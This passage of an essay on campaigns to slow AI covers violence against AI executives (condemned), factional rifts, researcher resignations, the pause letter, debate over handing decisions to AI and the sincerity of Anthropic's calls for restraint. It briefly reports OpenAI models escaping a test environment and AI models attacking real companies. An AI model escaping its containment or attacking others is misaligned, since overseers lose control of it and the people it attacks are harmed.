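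This history should worry anyone who assumes that raising the alarm can only help. But it doesn't show how much the warnings sped up advanced AI, since other companies and universities were also making progress. The donors and founders in these examples mostly acted on the message that someone careful should build AI first, and had not tried to slow it down, so advocates of restraint can fairly say that Landau-Taylor's best evidence is about the strategy they reject.

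Warnings may also do less harm now, because governments and investors already know that AI is important. Events in 2026 only partly support Landau-Taylor's prediction about the military. Trump has resisted guardrails because he wants to keep America's lead, as Landau-Taylor might have predicted, but members of Congress have also proposed three bills to restrain the companies. Campaigners can choose their words to avoid making officials want a superintelligence. Telling officials that it would be extremely powerful may make them want one, but they have less reason to if they hear that nobody could control it.

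Landau-Taylor also doubts that a delay would help even if it could be achieved. He thinks American institutions are in decline, so a government in ten years might handle AI worse than today's. But most people who favor a delay want the time for technical research, and findings about how AI models work don't disappear when governments get worse. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, discussing *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, added that a dangerous technology would probably do smaller kinds of damage before it could wipe out humanity, and that slower development would leave more time to respond.

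He was also confident, in January 2025, that there was no good reason to expect superintelligence soon. That view is much harder to defend after METR's estimate that Anthropic's rate of progress has roughly doubled. He would rather campaigners worked on improving institutions in general. That is worth doing anyway, but it would take far longer than the year or two that some forecasters now think is left.

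### Violence and the law

Someone who believed any possible strategy was worth trying might consider violence. Nearly everyone who campaigns to slow AI rules it out. lc borrowed the comparison with Israel, whose methods include sabotage, but proposed only persuasion and nonviolent resistance. The measures Grace lists are ordinary too. For example, she suggests that journals could verify a dangerous result and record who found it first without publishing the details. In the 1940s, the physicist Leo Szilard and his colleagues arranged something similar to keep nuclear research from helping Germany.

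The question became a practical one early on 10 April 2026, when a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Dockery and Camino Gonzalez (2026), in *Molotov cocktail thrown at Sam Altman's home, man arrested*, reported OpenAI's statement that no one was hurt. Someone fired a gun at the house within the next few days. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After attacks on Sam Altman’s home, experts see parallels*, reported that the authorities attributed the first attack to hatred of AI.

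Prosecutors charged a 20-year-old Texas man with attempted murder and attempted arson over the firebombing, and he pleaded not guilty. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026), in The Wall Street Journal, reported that police found a document advocating killing the chief executives and investors of AI companies. New details about his mental health emerged at a hearing in July, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

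Five days after the firebombing, a man slipped into Anthropic's lobby behind an employee and told a guard that someone was going to kill one of the company's executives. Ellis and colleagues found that San Francisco police had responded to several threats against staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that vandals damaged an AI laboratory in September and left graffiti urging people to burn data centres.

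Campaign groups quickly condemned the attack on Altman's home. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026) called it "despicable and utterly indefensible". PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt, had to explain a slight connection with the suspect. Its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned all violence, intimidation and harassment, and said that he had joined its public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None of them explicitly called for violence, although PauseAI said one was "ambiguous", according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) described the questions both groups then faced.

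Three days after the firebombing, Yudkowsky (2026) argued in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that violence by individuals could not stop superintelligence. The practical case against it is strong even for someone who thinks the risk is very high. Many companies in several countries are building advanced AI, so an attack on one person stops almost none of the work. It also gives companies a reason to become more secretive, and it drives away the voters and officials whose support any law or treaty would need.

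Some readers doubted that violence always fails. One pointed out that the American revolutionaries had succeeded, and that successful movements tend to hide or excuse the violence in their past. Another had reviewed the research on protests and was 80 per cent confident that violent ones don't work, 90 per cent confident that peaceful ones do, and only 40 per cent confident that violent ones backfire. A critic replied that journals would be reluctant to publish a paper showing that violence works. These doubts about the evidence are fair, but they don't strengthen the case for violence against AI companies, because an attack on one company would leave the others free to continue.

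One reader's more serious complaint was that a long argument about what works can sound as if the writer would approve of murder if it were effective. The main reason not to try to kill people for their work is that it is wrong, not that it would fail. When someone asked Yudkowsky whether terrorism would be justified if it were practical, he denied saying so and pointed to his older essay on why ends don't justify means among humans. In it he argues that people are very good at convincing themselves that a harmful act serves the greater good, so they should keep to the rule against such acts even when breaking it seems right. This is also the best answer to someone who puts *d* at 0.99 and finds that an attack passes the expected-value test, because the more terrible the act, the more likely it is that the calculation is wrong.

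The same rule would exclude a suggestion by one of lc's readers to use an existing AI model to cause enough harm to frighten governments into acting. Another reader had been considering a similar idea for two years but worried that it might backfire. Either way, it would hurt innocent people, and campaigners would have caused the kind of accident they were warning about.

After the attack, some people blamed warnings about extinction. Yudkowsky accepts that a movement's leaders should ask their followers to behave, but says that nobody can expect them to succeed every time. By the arithmetic of the unilateralist's curse, if each member of a movement of 50,000 has a one-in-50,000 chance of turning violent, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one will. If one violent member were enough to silence a movement, hardly any large movement could speak. Combs (2026), in *'AI evangelism' is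 contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, reported that the industry's own talk of AI as disruptive and inevitable can also make people desperate.

Critics also accuse Yudkowsky himself of calling for violence. His TIME article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023) urged governments to ban large training runs and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He was describing how states might enforce an international agreement, as MIRI's draft treaty later did. Unlike a lone attacker, a government can publish a rule in advance, warn violators and give them time to comply, and its citizens can vote it out if it abuses that power.

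The distinction is important, but it doesn't make such a strike right. The strike would still kill people, and a country that never joined the agreement has not consented to its rules. Yudkowsky wrote that preventing extinction by AI should take priority over preventing a full nuclear war. That is right if the bombed data centre would almost certainly have caused extinction. If the chance was a few per cent, the governments enforcing the treaty might start a nuclear war to prevent an unlikely catastrophe.

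## How efforts at restraint come to look like a fight between factions

Even a polite request to slow down can start a quarrel, because many people who fear advanced AI have friends, colleagues or employers who are building it. Campaigners against other industries rarely have this problem. In a comparison also carried by the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022), Alexander imagines a "fossil fuel community" in which Exxon and Shell work on "fossil fuel capabilities", Greenpeace and the Sierra Club work on "fossil fuel safety", and Greta Thunberg might get bored of protesting and become a coal baron.

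Alexander allowed that the arrangement might make sense to people at DeepMind and OpenAI, since building aeroplanes and stopping them from crashing are jobs that go well together. But safety engineers at an aircraft company don't usually think the company should stop building aircraft until somebody discovers how to land one, whereas many people in AI safety believe something like that about superintelligence.

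The mildest protest Alexander considered was glaring a little at a friend who takes a capabilities job, instead of getting excited about the friend's new project. An environmentalist can oppose a coal mine without spoiling a friendship, but in AI even this gesture strains one, and people may avoid it for that reason alone.

Jeffrey Heninger's reply to Astral Codex Ten explained the closeness by sorting environmentalists into three kinds. Some want less economic activity. Others want plenty of energy from sources such as wind or nuclear power. A third group accepts that people will keep burning fossil fuels and tries to make this cleaner, for example with pipelines that leak less. Heninger wouldn't be surprised if a pipeline safety expert went to oil industry parties or later founded a fracking company, and he thinks most AI safety researchers are like that expert. They expect AGI to shape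 the future and want it to go well. He would like more people in AI to resemble the supporters of wind and nuclear power and pursue long life or abundant energy directly, without assuming that someone must build AGI first.

The closeness also affects who counts as an expert. One of lc's readers asked how much harder it would be to limit fossil fuels if climatology did not exist and the only recognised authorities on burning oil were petroleum engineers and executives. The reader thought AI was in roughly that position, and so for years opposed calls for a ban, hoping to win over the industry by not antagonising it. The reader later changed sides, partly because AGI seemed to be coming sooner.

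Carlsmith's career shows how easily a case for restraint can look factional. He spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy and came to lead a team that studied how the foundation should think about advanced AI. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he announced that he was joining Anthropic to help design the character of its model, Claude. He then published his case for restraining AI development while working for one of the companies it would restrain. Readers could see this as a conflict of interest or as a sign that companies might accept limits, but neither reaction helps them judge whether his argument is right.

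### How a warning turns into a quarrel

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher whom Grace quotes, thought a campaign to slow AGI through regulation would fail because nearly everyone likes new technology and the jobs and cures it brings. He also thought the campaign would do great harm, because AI researchers would come to see safety people as "their enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever".

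In reply to lc, Byrnes described a conversation he feared, in which someone tells a capabilities researcher off for hastening the apocalypse and the researcher tells them to get lost. When someone else later brings a much better argument, the researcher doesn't listen, because he thinks he has already heard it and it was stupid. Byrnes recommended treating capabilities researchers as future allies. He made an exception for people who already accepted the danger, and thought lc's blunt conversation with EleutherAI had probably gone well because the people there did.

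A public campaign can go wrong in a similar way. A demand to halt frontier AI may not name anyone, but so few companies train frontier models that everybody in the field knows whose work it would stop. A researcher at one of them has to decide whether the demand is a sincere warning or an attack, and the easiest clue is who made it. If it seems to come from a hostile group, the researcher is likely to defend the company by saying that its staff are decent and care about safety. That may be true, but decent people can still build a model they can't control. The campaigner, who wanted to talk about the model, feels ignored and becomes ruder, and the researcher takes the rudeness as proof that the demand was an attack.

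People judge a proposal partly by who they think made it. During the Cold War, Constance Stillinger, Lee Ross and colleagues asked American pedestrians about a plan for the United States and the Soviet Union to make deep cuts in their nuclear weapons. When the researchers attributed the plan to President Reagan, 90 per cent of respondents thought it was even-handed or good for the United States. When they attributed the same plan to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, only 44 per cent did. This reaction was partly reasonable, because who proposes a plan can be a clue to a hidden catch. But a call to slow AI could lose support in the same way if people thought it came from a side they distrusted.

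People also take criticism better from an insider. In *"It's OK if we say it, but you can't"*, Hornsey, Oppes and Svensson (2002) showed Australians criticisms of Australians. Readers were less defensive when they believed the critic was Australian than when they attributed the same criticism to a foreigner. Hornsey and Imani (2004) later found that a foreign critic's long experience of the country made little difference. Readers seemed to care more about whether the critic meant to be constructive. Nationality is a much older loyalty than working at an AI company, so the effect may be weaker among AI researchers. If it applies to them, the friendships in Alexander's parody are an advantage, because they let people who want a slowdown ask for it as colleagues.

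Groups with similar beliefs can still fight, however. Another of lc's readers supported asking capabilities researchers to stop, but pointed out that Protestants and Catholics had fought despite agreeing on so much. When two groups share most of their beliefs, the remaining difference can become the main way to tell them apart. Onlookers can also make a disagreement look bigger than it is. The interviewer Michaël Trazzi titled part of a conversation with Grace "Contra Scott Alexander On Slowing Down AI Progress", after Alexander's essay *Why Not Slow AI Progress?* Alexander linked to the interview, but wasn't sure that she disagreed with him.

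Campaigners can also look for bad motives in their opponents. A reader who had spent time among supporters of cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, said that they blamed their lack of success on other people's stupidity or attachment to death, which made them look even more eccentric. Someone who blames every objection to a pause on greed is making the same mistake and will miss the objections that are correct.

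### Whether asking for caution is a betrayal

Opponents of slowing AI sometimes call such efforts "defecting" against AI researchers. In game theory, defecting means abandoning cooperation for private gain, and in ordinary speech the word suggests treachery. Grace thinks the charge is mistaken. AI researchers presumably don't want to destroy the world, and many of them believe that AI might do so, so urging them to be careful helps them avoid an outcome they fear. In surveys, the median machine learning researcher put the chance of human extinction at 5 to 10 per cent, and about half were more pessimistic than Grace.

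Grace also denies that capabilities people have any moral right to endanger everyone else. On the usual account, safety people cooperate by keeping quiet about what they want, and capabilities people cooperate by carrying on as before. Grace accepts that the weaker side may have to behave like this. But she thinks its members should then give the practical reason, "we might get punished", and stop saying "we shouldn't defect", which makes it sound wrong to use what little power they have. If anything here deserves to be called defection, she thinks it is building machines that could plausibly destroy the world, or standing by while others do.

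She admits that the matter would be harder if the researchers were confident that their work was safe and she merely disagreed. But she doubts that a responsible person could be very confident when the typical expert is so worried.

Grace also worries that the word makes the conflict worse. She imagines someone describing every evening with friends as "cheating on my partner". The evenings are innocent, but the partner may reasonably start to feel hurt. Similarly, AI researchers may start to think of a request for caution as a betrayal if they hear safety people describe it as one.

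Her last objection is to the word "we". When people say that "we" would damage "our" relations with the AI companies by asking for regulation, they usually mean the AI safety community. Even if that community owed the companies its silence, the billions of other people with a stake in the result don't, and any of them could campaign. People make a similar mistake when they reason as if they were the United States and forget that China could propose a slowdown too.

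By 2026 many of the people asking for restraint were outsiders, including members of Congress and the celebrities who signed the 2025 statement against superintelligence. They have no friendships in the laboratories to protect. AI researchers may listen to them less readily than to colleagues, but a law can work without the researchers' support. Much alignment work, by contrast, depends on people inside the companies choosing to do it well.

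Grace answers the moral charge better than she answers Byrnes, who was predicting how researchers would react, whether or not their reaction was justified. His prediction now looks too gloomy, at least for people who already worked at the companies. In July 2026 more than 1,300 of them signed the letter asking for tools to slow automated AI research. Their letter shows that colleagues can call for restraint without becoming outcasts. But these were insiders asking for the means to slow down, not for a halt, and AI models had recently attacked real companies. An outsider who demands that a lab close may still get the reaction Byrnes feared.

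### What people kept to themselves

In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum in the autumn of 2023, Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, and a co-author who signed as Gabe complained that the safety community had been far too careful to protect its friendships. They said they had met many people who privately thought AGI development should stop but wouldn't say so in public, some because they wanted to keep their ties with the laboratories and others because they wanted to seem reasonable to politicians. So when Leahy and Gabe called for a stop, they kept hearing that most of the safety community disagreed.

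Leahy and Gabe were especially angry about responsible scaling policies, in which a company promises to add safeguards, or pause, as its models reach set levels of danger. People who privately wanted a halt had loudly endorsed these policies, which made a halt look like the extreme option. They said that hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads others is lying, whatever the motive.

Some readers thought the post was unfair. One pointed out that someone who wants a $20-an-hour minimum wage can honestly campaign for $15 if only $15 could pass. Another asked whether most people at Open Philanthropy or on the companies' safety teams wanted all AGI progress to stop. If they didn't, the post was treating honest disagreement as dishonesty.

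These are good objections to the word "lying", but someone can mislead people without telling a lie. The campaigner for $15 is honest only if she would admit to preferring $20 when asked. One reader described a US Senate hearing in May 2023 at which a senator asked Sam Altman about his earlier statement that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. The senator then mentioned jobs, and Altman talked about those. Another witness, the psychologist Gary Marcus, remarked that Altman still hadn't told them his worst fear. Altman then said that it was causing "significant harm to the world", a phrase much too mild for extinction. Senators who relied on that answer could have badly underestimated what he thought was at stake.

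The discussion of the post went much as Byrnes might have expected. Leahy and Gabe had accused a group of people of lying for personal gain, and by far the most popular comment was about their use of the word "lying". Their claim that continuing AI development carried more than a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone got much less attention than their tone, and another reader complained that hardly anyone was discussing their main point.

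Three years later, people inside the companies were saying such things openly. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, two of his colleagues publicly supported much of what he said. According to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that the more senior a developer's employees were, the more worried they tended to be. Both men kept their jobs, so fear of losing one's job is no longer a very good excuse for silence, at least at Anthropic.

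### Leaving or staying

Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI before Anthropic, said that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff had, but believed they must build superintelligence first because nobody else would be as careful. Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team shortly before, and *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes former colleagues who were terrified of the systems they were building and felt trapped. They believed that less conscientious people would replace them if they left, but that they might take part in an enormous harm if they stayed.

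In October Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), addressed to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He said that for years he had believed what he needed to believe to keep doing research he loved. He asked them to think honestly about whether they wanted to take part in work that might be leading humanity to disaster. He thought safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough and sometimes gave way to making the next model easier to ship.

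Bengio said that he wasn't judging those who stayed, and granted that they had real reasons, including far better access to information and resources than the public has. He was also recruiting for LawZero, a nonprofit he had founded that is trying to build AI that is safe by design, and he told his readers that it lacked time and people like them. This gives him an interest in the answer, though he might well have founded LawZero because he already held his view.

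The usual reply is that if careful people leave, careless people will run the companies. In 2022, one of lc's readers argued that a campaign to get DeepMind researchers to quit would persuade the worried ones first, leaving AGI to those who worried least. lc answered that nobody would tell Iranian nuclear scientists to stay at their posts as a check on their more radical colleagues. If a researcher's main effect is to bring AGI closer, good intentions don't make up for it.

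Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, and 300 of them would refuse to train a model they thought too dangerous. If half of those 300 resign and the company replaces them with people who would go ahead, the share who would refuse falls from 30 per cent to 15. If the company can't replace them, the share falls to about 18 per cent, but the company also has 15 per cent fewer researchers and probably makes slower progress. The case for staying is therefore strongest for cautious researchers whom the company could easily replace with people who are equally skilled but less cautious.

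That describes some safety researchers better than it describes star researchers. Fried and Mills (2026) reported in *AI's rebellion phase* that a small group of elite researchers was challenging executives at OpenAI and other companies, and that any deal to slow down might need their approval. They have this influence because the companies can't easily replace them. They can press for restraint by staying, but leaving would also hurt the company a great deal. A star researcher who says that leaving would make no difference because someone else would do the job is probably wrong.

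Staying also does little good if nobody is ever willing to refuse. Bengio quotes Coxon describing colleagues who had accepted that the race was happening and kept their heads down, trying to make their own part of it as safe as possible. If Coxon is right, the 300 people in the example might never use their power. Before deciding to stay, a researcher could list what the company would have to do for them to need to resign, and show the list to someone outside the company. Without such a list, they could easily accept each new risk because it is only slightly worse than the last.

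Researchers who leave an AI company and those who stay can also support each other. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) found in *AISN #81* that public attention to AI risk rose sharply after Coxon's announcement, helped by company leaders' calls for a slowdown. Coxon was harder to dismiss as a disgruntled former employee once Hubinger and Marks had agreed with him while still working there. Benton, meanwhile, was moving to METR. If METR's evaluators get the access that Amodei has proposed, worried researchers will be able to leave a company and still see what it is building.

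The argument over whether to resign becomes factional when people treat resigning as a test of whether someone truly cares about safety. Hubinger has worked on these problems for almost a decade, according to Benton, whom he used to manage. He may be right or wrong about where he can do the most good, but staying in his job does not by itself show that he doesn't care.

### The pause letter and the ethics researchers

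The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter antagonized people who might have been its allies. Its first footnote cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a paper on the harms of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, as evidence that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" could pose profound risks. Within days, Bender, Gebru and two of their co-authors, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, publicly rejected the letter. They said such language exaggerated what the systems could do and encouraged people to imagine a mind behind the text, which their paper had warned against.

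They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarking AI-generated text and images. But they objected that it ignored harm already taking place: companies were exploiting workers and taking other people's data, synthetic media was spreading, and power was concentrating in a few hands. They wanted governments to make companies disclose what was in their training data and answer for what their products did.

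Part of this was a real disagreement about the technology. The letter's supporters thought developers were on their way to building systems that nobody could control, while the ethics researchers thought this was a fantasy that helped the companies advertise. The escape of OpenAI's models from a test environment in July 2026 is evidence for the supporters' view, but it doesn't weaken the complaints about workers, data and power.

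The two groups also disagreed about priorities. If people have only so much attention to give AI, alarm about extinction might leave less for discrimination or stolen work. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained their greater concern. Legislators' time and foundations' money may be scarcer than public concern, so the ethics researchers could still be right that alarm about extinction leaves less of those for present harms.

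Other parts of the quarrel had more to do with who was speaking. The ethics researchers criticised the institute's links with longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority. Those links might explain why the letter said little about present harms, but they have no bearing on whether a pause was a good idea. Gebru also had reason to be wary of powerful people in technology. She had lost her job at Google in 2020 in a dispute over this paper, and a letter signed by Elon Musk cited it to support a claim she rejected. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Reuters that citing someone only meant claiming their support for the sentence containing the citation. This was a poor defence because the cited researchers objected to that sentence.

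To separate objections to the letter's substance from those based on loyalty, we can ask which would remain if different people had written it. The complaints about exaggeration and neglected harms would, but the complaint about longtermism mostly wouldn't. Both groups wanted outside scrutiny of the companies and disliked the rush to build ever larger models. They could have campaigned together for rules on those points while still disagreeing about extinction.

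### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about whether people should ever hand decisions over to superintelligent AI. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some of Anthropic's employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority to such systems. They reasoned that if AI clearly became better than people at preventing disasters or curing disease, it would be irrational, or even unethical, to refuse.

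Mills also collected remarks by Amodei, who had said that society would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI, and that AI systems might one day lead research projects and give orders to human scientists. Amodei had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

Two of Amodei's rivals had argued for human control over AI without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted to "surrender human free will". *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he opposed letting AI govern but had mixed views on letting it perform tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. *Anthropic CEO warns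 against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes".

So Amodei, Wang and Altman had all taken the same side on who should govern. The quarrel was partly about wording. Mills described the view that people should surrender *some* decision-making power, while the headline was about surrendering free will. Amodei could truthfully deny the headline without denying that some of his employees held the view Mills described.

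People also confused forecasts with recommendations. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Mills that expecting a handover was extremely common in AI safety circles, but that only some who expected it thought it would be good. A researcher who predicts that people will gradually leave every important decision to AI may be giving the best reason to slow down. Listeners who assume that everyone in AI safety circles wants the handover will mistake this warning for an admission that the researcher wants it.

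Real disagreements remained, including over which tasks are so important that automating them amounts to governing. A machine that drives a car makes life-and-death decisions, but hardly anyone would call it a ruler. Running a hospital, a central bank or an army is much closer to governing. Amodei had said in February that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their enemies used them first, which is hard to reconcile with a clear division between tasks and government. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that his reply did not address his earlier remarks.

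Instead he questioned his rivals' motives. He accused some chief executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", and said that they repeated slogans about human control without building their products any differently. The complaint may be fair, since all these companies sell systems that take over human work. But he was explaining his critics' views by their interests, much as they had treated opinions inside Anthropic as a rival company's creed. Company loyalty did not decide everyone's position, though. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reported that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, agreed with Amodei about the slogans.

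Amodei's reply also made two proposals for restraint. He wrote that companies might need to limit how far AI could build its own successors without human involvement, and to slow or stop some uses of AI so that workers had time to adjust. Reporters could have asked Wang and Altman whether they would accept those limits, which would have shown how much they were prepared to give up to keep humans in control. But the headlines in Axios, Newsweek, The Next Web and The Straits Times were all about free will or human control.

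## What gives a campaign for slowing AI legitimacy and what costs it

The researchers and executives who argue over AI have often known one another for years, but most voters have never met any of them and must judge from a distance whether to take a call for restraint seriously. Here, a campaign has legitimacy when the public accepts that the people asking for restraint are entitled to ask and mean what they say. Either can be true without the other. A chief executive may be sincere but have no right to decide for everyone how fast AI should develop, while a member of Congress who has every right to propose limits may be doing so only to win votes.

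An argument for slowing AI is no weaker when a hypocrite makes it. But a slowdown would have to last through several elections while companies and customers gave up things they wanted, and it would be hard to sustain if people thought someone was fooling them.

### When the market leader asks everyone to slow down

Amodei called for pacing in September 2026, when, as Karpf points out, Anthropic was winning the race he wanted to slow. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, was talking about a potential market of $30 trillion, and had just had two profitable quarters in a row. A general slowdown could suit a company in that position, because if every developer waits the same length of time, the company in front will probably stay there. Amodei wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He was presumably reassuring companies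 that feared falling behind, but anyone who already distrusted Anthropic could read this as a plan to keep its lead.

Karpf believes that Amodei has a conscience and means what he writes, but puts his commercial ambitions first, since he is "not worried enough to delay going public". Amodei wants governments to require tests and audits that Anthropic already carries out, so its rivals would have to do more to comply than Anthropic would. Karpf also expects the company to revise its proposals whenever they get in its way. He concludes that the industry should not design its own regulation, however good its leaders' intentions. He notes that Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, thinks the agency could already do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

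Karpf is especially doubtful about evaluators who work inside the companies. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If an evaluator does similar work there for a fifth of that, Karpf expects them to apply to Anthropic eventually. If the evaluator earns as much as the staff, the money will probably come from the company's investors. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

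This is a serious problem, but it has ordinary remedies. A government agency could pay the evaluators from a levy on all frontier developers. It could also bar evaluators from working for a company until two or three years after they inspected it. If Anthropic supported such rules, critics would find it harder to accuse the company of choosing its own examiners.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's chief adviser on AI, made a harsher charge in October 2025, accusing Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means a company or industry shaping rules to serve its own interests, for example by getting officials to impose costs that only large firms can afford. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups.

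The following March, Sacks said that Anthropic wanted companies to need Washington's permission to release models or sell chips. But he allowed that its reasons might be ideological, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative site. That concession matters because a company that sincerely believes in heavy regulation may be wrong, but it is not running a scam. By August he was repeating the original charge. Fortune (2026) reported that the investor Gavin Baker had said on Sacks's podcast, citing unnamed people, that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Sacks called this "hubristic".

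Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder whose post had provoked Sacks, replied that simple rules with thresholds to protect startups could help "the entire ecosystem". In remarks reported by The Decoder, he compared such rules to the labels on food and medicine, and said that openness now could prevent the kind of restrictive reaction that hurt nuclear power.

Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it is a poor tool for crushing startups. That threshold does less to answer Karpf. The waiting period and other measures Amodei proposed in 2026 would mainly affect a handful of giants, and Karpf's worry is that they would preserve the current ranking among them.

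Other observers took Anthropic's side. Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, had defended the company. Albergotti (2025), Semafor's technology editor, drew on long experience of corporate spin in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* to judge that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking". Sacks has interests of his own. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) report in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* that executives at his venture capital firm are among the directors of Innovation Council Action, a political group. Disqualifying people with a financial interest would exclude nearly all of the best-known participants in this argument.

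Amodei answers partly by citing his record, writing that Anthropic has always pressed for well-considered regulation, even when people accused it of hype, "doomerism" or regulatory capture. He also describes losing his father to a disease that doctors could cure a few years later, and surviving an early cancer himself, so he has personal reasons to want AI's medical benefits soon. This makes it easier to believe that he would not ask for delay lightly. But readers can't tell from an essay whether its author will stay cautious when caution becomes expensive.

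### How much a sacrifice proves

Suppose a voter thinks a company's leader is equally likely to be sincere about safety or to be using it for profit. Suppose 80 per cent of sincere leaders would call for a slowdown, and 60 per cent of self-interested ones would too, because it makes them look responsible. Out of 100 leaders of each kind, 80 sincere and 60 self-interested ones would make the call. Hearing a leader make it should therefore raise the voter's estimate that the leader is sincere only from 50 per cent to 80/140, or about 57 per cent.

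Now suppose the leader does something costly, such as delaying a valuable product, that only 30 per cent of sincere leaders and 5 per cent of self-interested ones would do. The chance of sincerity rises to 30/35, or 86 per cent. In general, if *h* is the voter's starting estimate, and sincere and self-interested leaders would act with probabilities *a* and *b*, the new estimate is

*ha* / (*ha* + (1 − *h*)*b*).

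What matters is the ratio of *a* to *b*, which is 1.3 for the call and 6 for the sacrifice.

| Voter's starting estimate that the leader is sincere | After a call for a slowdown | After a costly act | After the leader declines to take the costly act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13% | 40% | 8% |
| 50% | 57% | 86% | 42% |
| 90% | 92% | 98% | 87% |

A voter who starts with a 10 per cent estimate that the leader is sincere will still think the leader is probably insincere after one sacrifice, but a second, independent sacrifice of the same kind would raise the estimate to 80 per cent. The last column is relevant to Karpf's remark about going public. On these figures, most sincere leaders would decline any particular sacrifice, so Amodei's failure to delay the share sale is only weak evidence against him.

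The percentages are invented, and it is hard to judge how many self-interested leaders would make a given sacrifice. The six-week delay to Anthropic's next model is probably the largest sacrifice a frontier company has made by itself. But a company about to sell shares might also gain from a reputation for responsibility, and Anthropic wanted to use part of the delay to protect its models from theft, as any owner would. If 15 per cent of self-interested leaders would have accepted the delay, the voter's estimate rises only to 67 per cent. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic kept waiting after a rival had overtaken it, or supported a law that it could not later escape. The weak draft bill it circulated in October is evidence of self-interest, because a company can be bound by what it proposes in a draft law.

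Experiments on climate change suggest that audiences judge advocates by their own conduct. Attari, Krantz and Weber (2019), in *Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support*, had people consider advice from researchers who used either a lot of energy at home or very little. A large personal footprint badly damaged a researcher's credibility and reduced support for the policies they recommended. Much of the damage disappeared if the researcher had since cut back. An executive who asks for a slowdown while training ever larger models is in a similar position, but the audience has a better reason to object, because Anthropic's next model, for example, may add to the danger far more than one scientist's home energy use adds to climate change.

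### Borrowed arguments

Many more people worry about their jobs, their electricity bills or stolen creative work than about extinction, so campaigners who fear extinction are tempted to use those worries. A later reviewer of Grace's essay thought most of its arguments were good and that it had probably helped make slowing AI a much more common goal. But the reviewer had since seen people pursue that goal with arguments that seemed chosen for their effect.

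The reader objects that the arguments for halting AI because it puts people out of work, spreads false information or disturbs traditional romance would also have applied to a great many earlier inventions. Technological progress has done more than anything else to improve human life, which is a strong reason to doubt any case for stopping a technology. The argument from extinction avoids this problem because very few technologies could kill everyone. The reader also found the weaker arguments appealing and thought alliances were probably still worthwhile, but found it hard to stay in one without starting to mistake the allies' beliefs for one's own.

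That danger is real, but the reader is a little unfair to the allies. Tractors displaced farm workers over decades, and factories could hire them. A technology that could do nearly all office work within a few years would leave people much less time to find other work, so someone can fear it without having opposed the tractor. A writer who objects that a company copied her books without permission may not be asking for slower progress at all.

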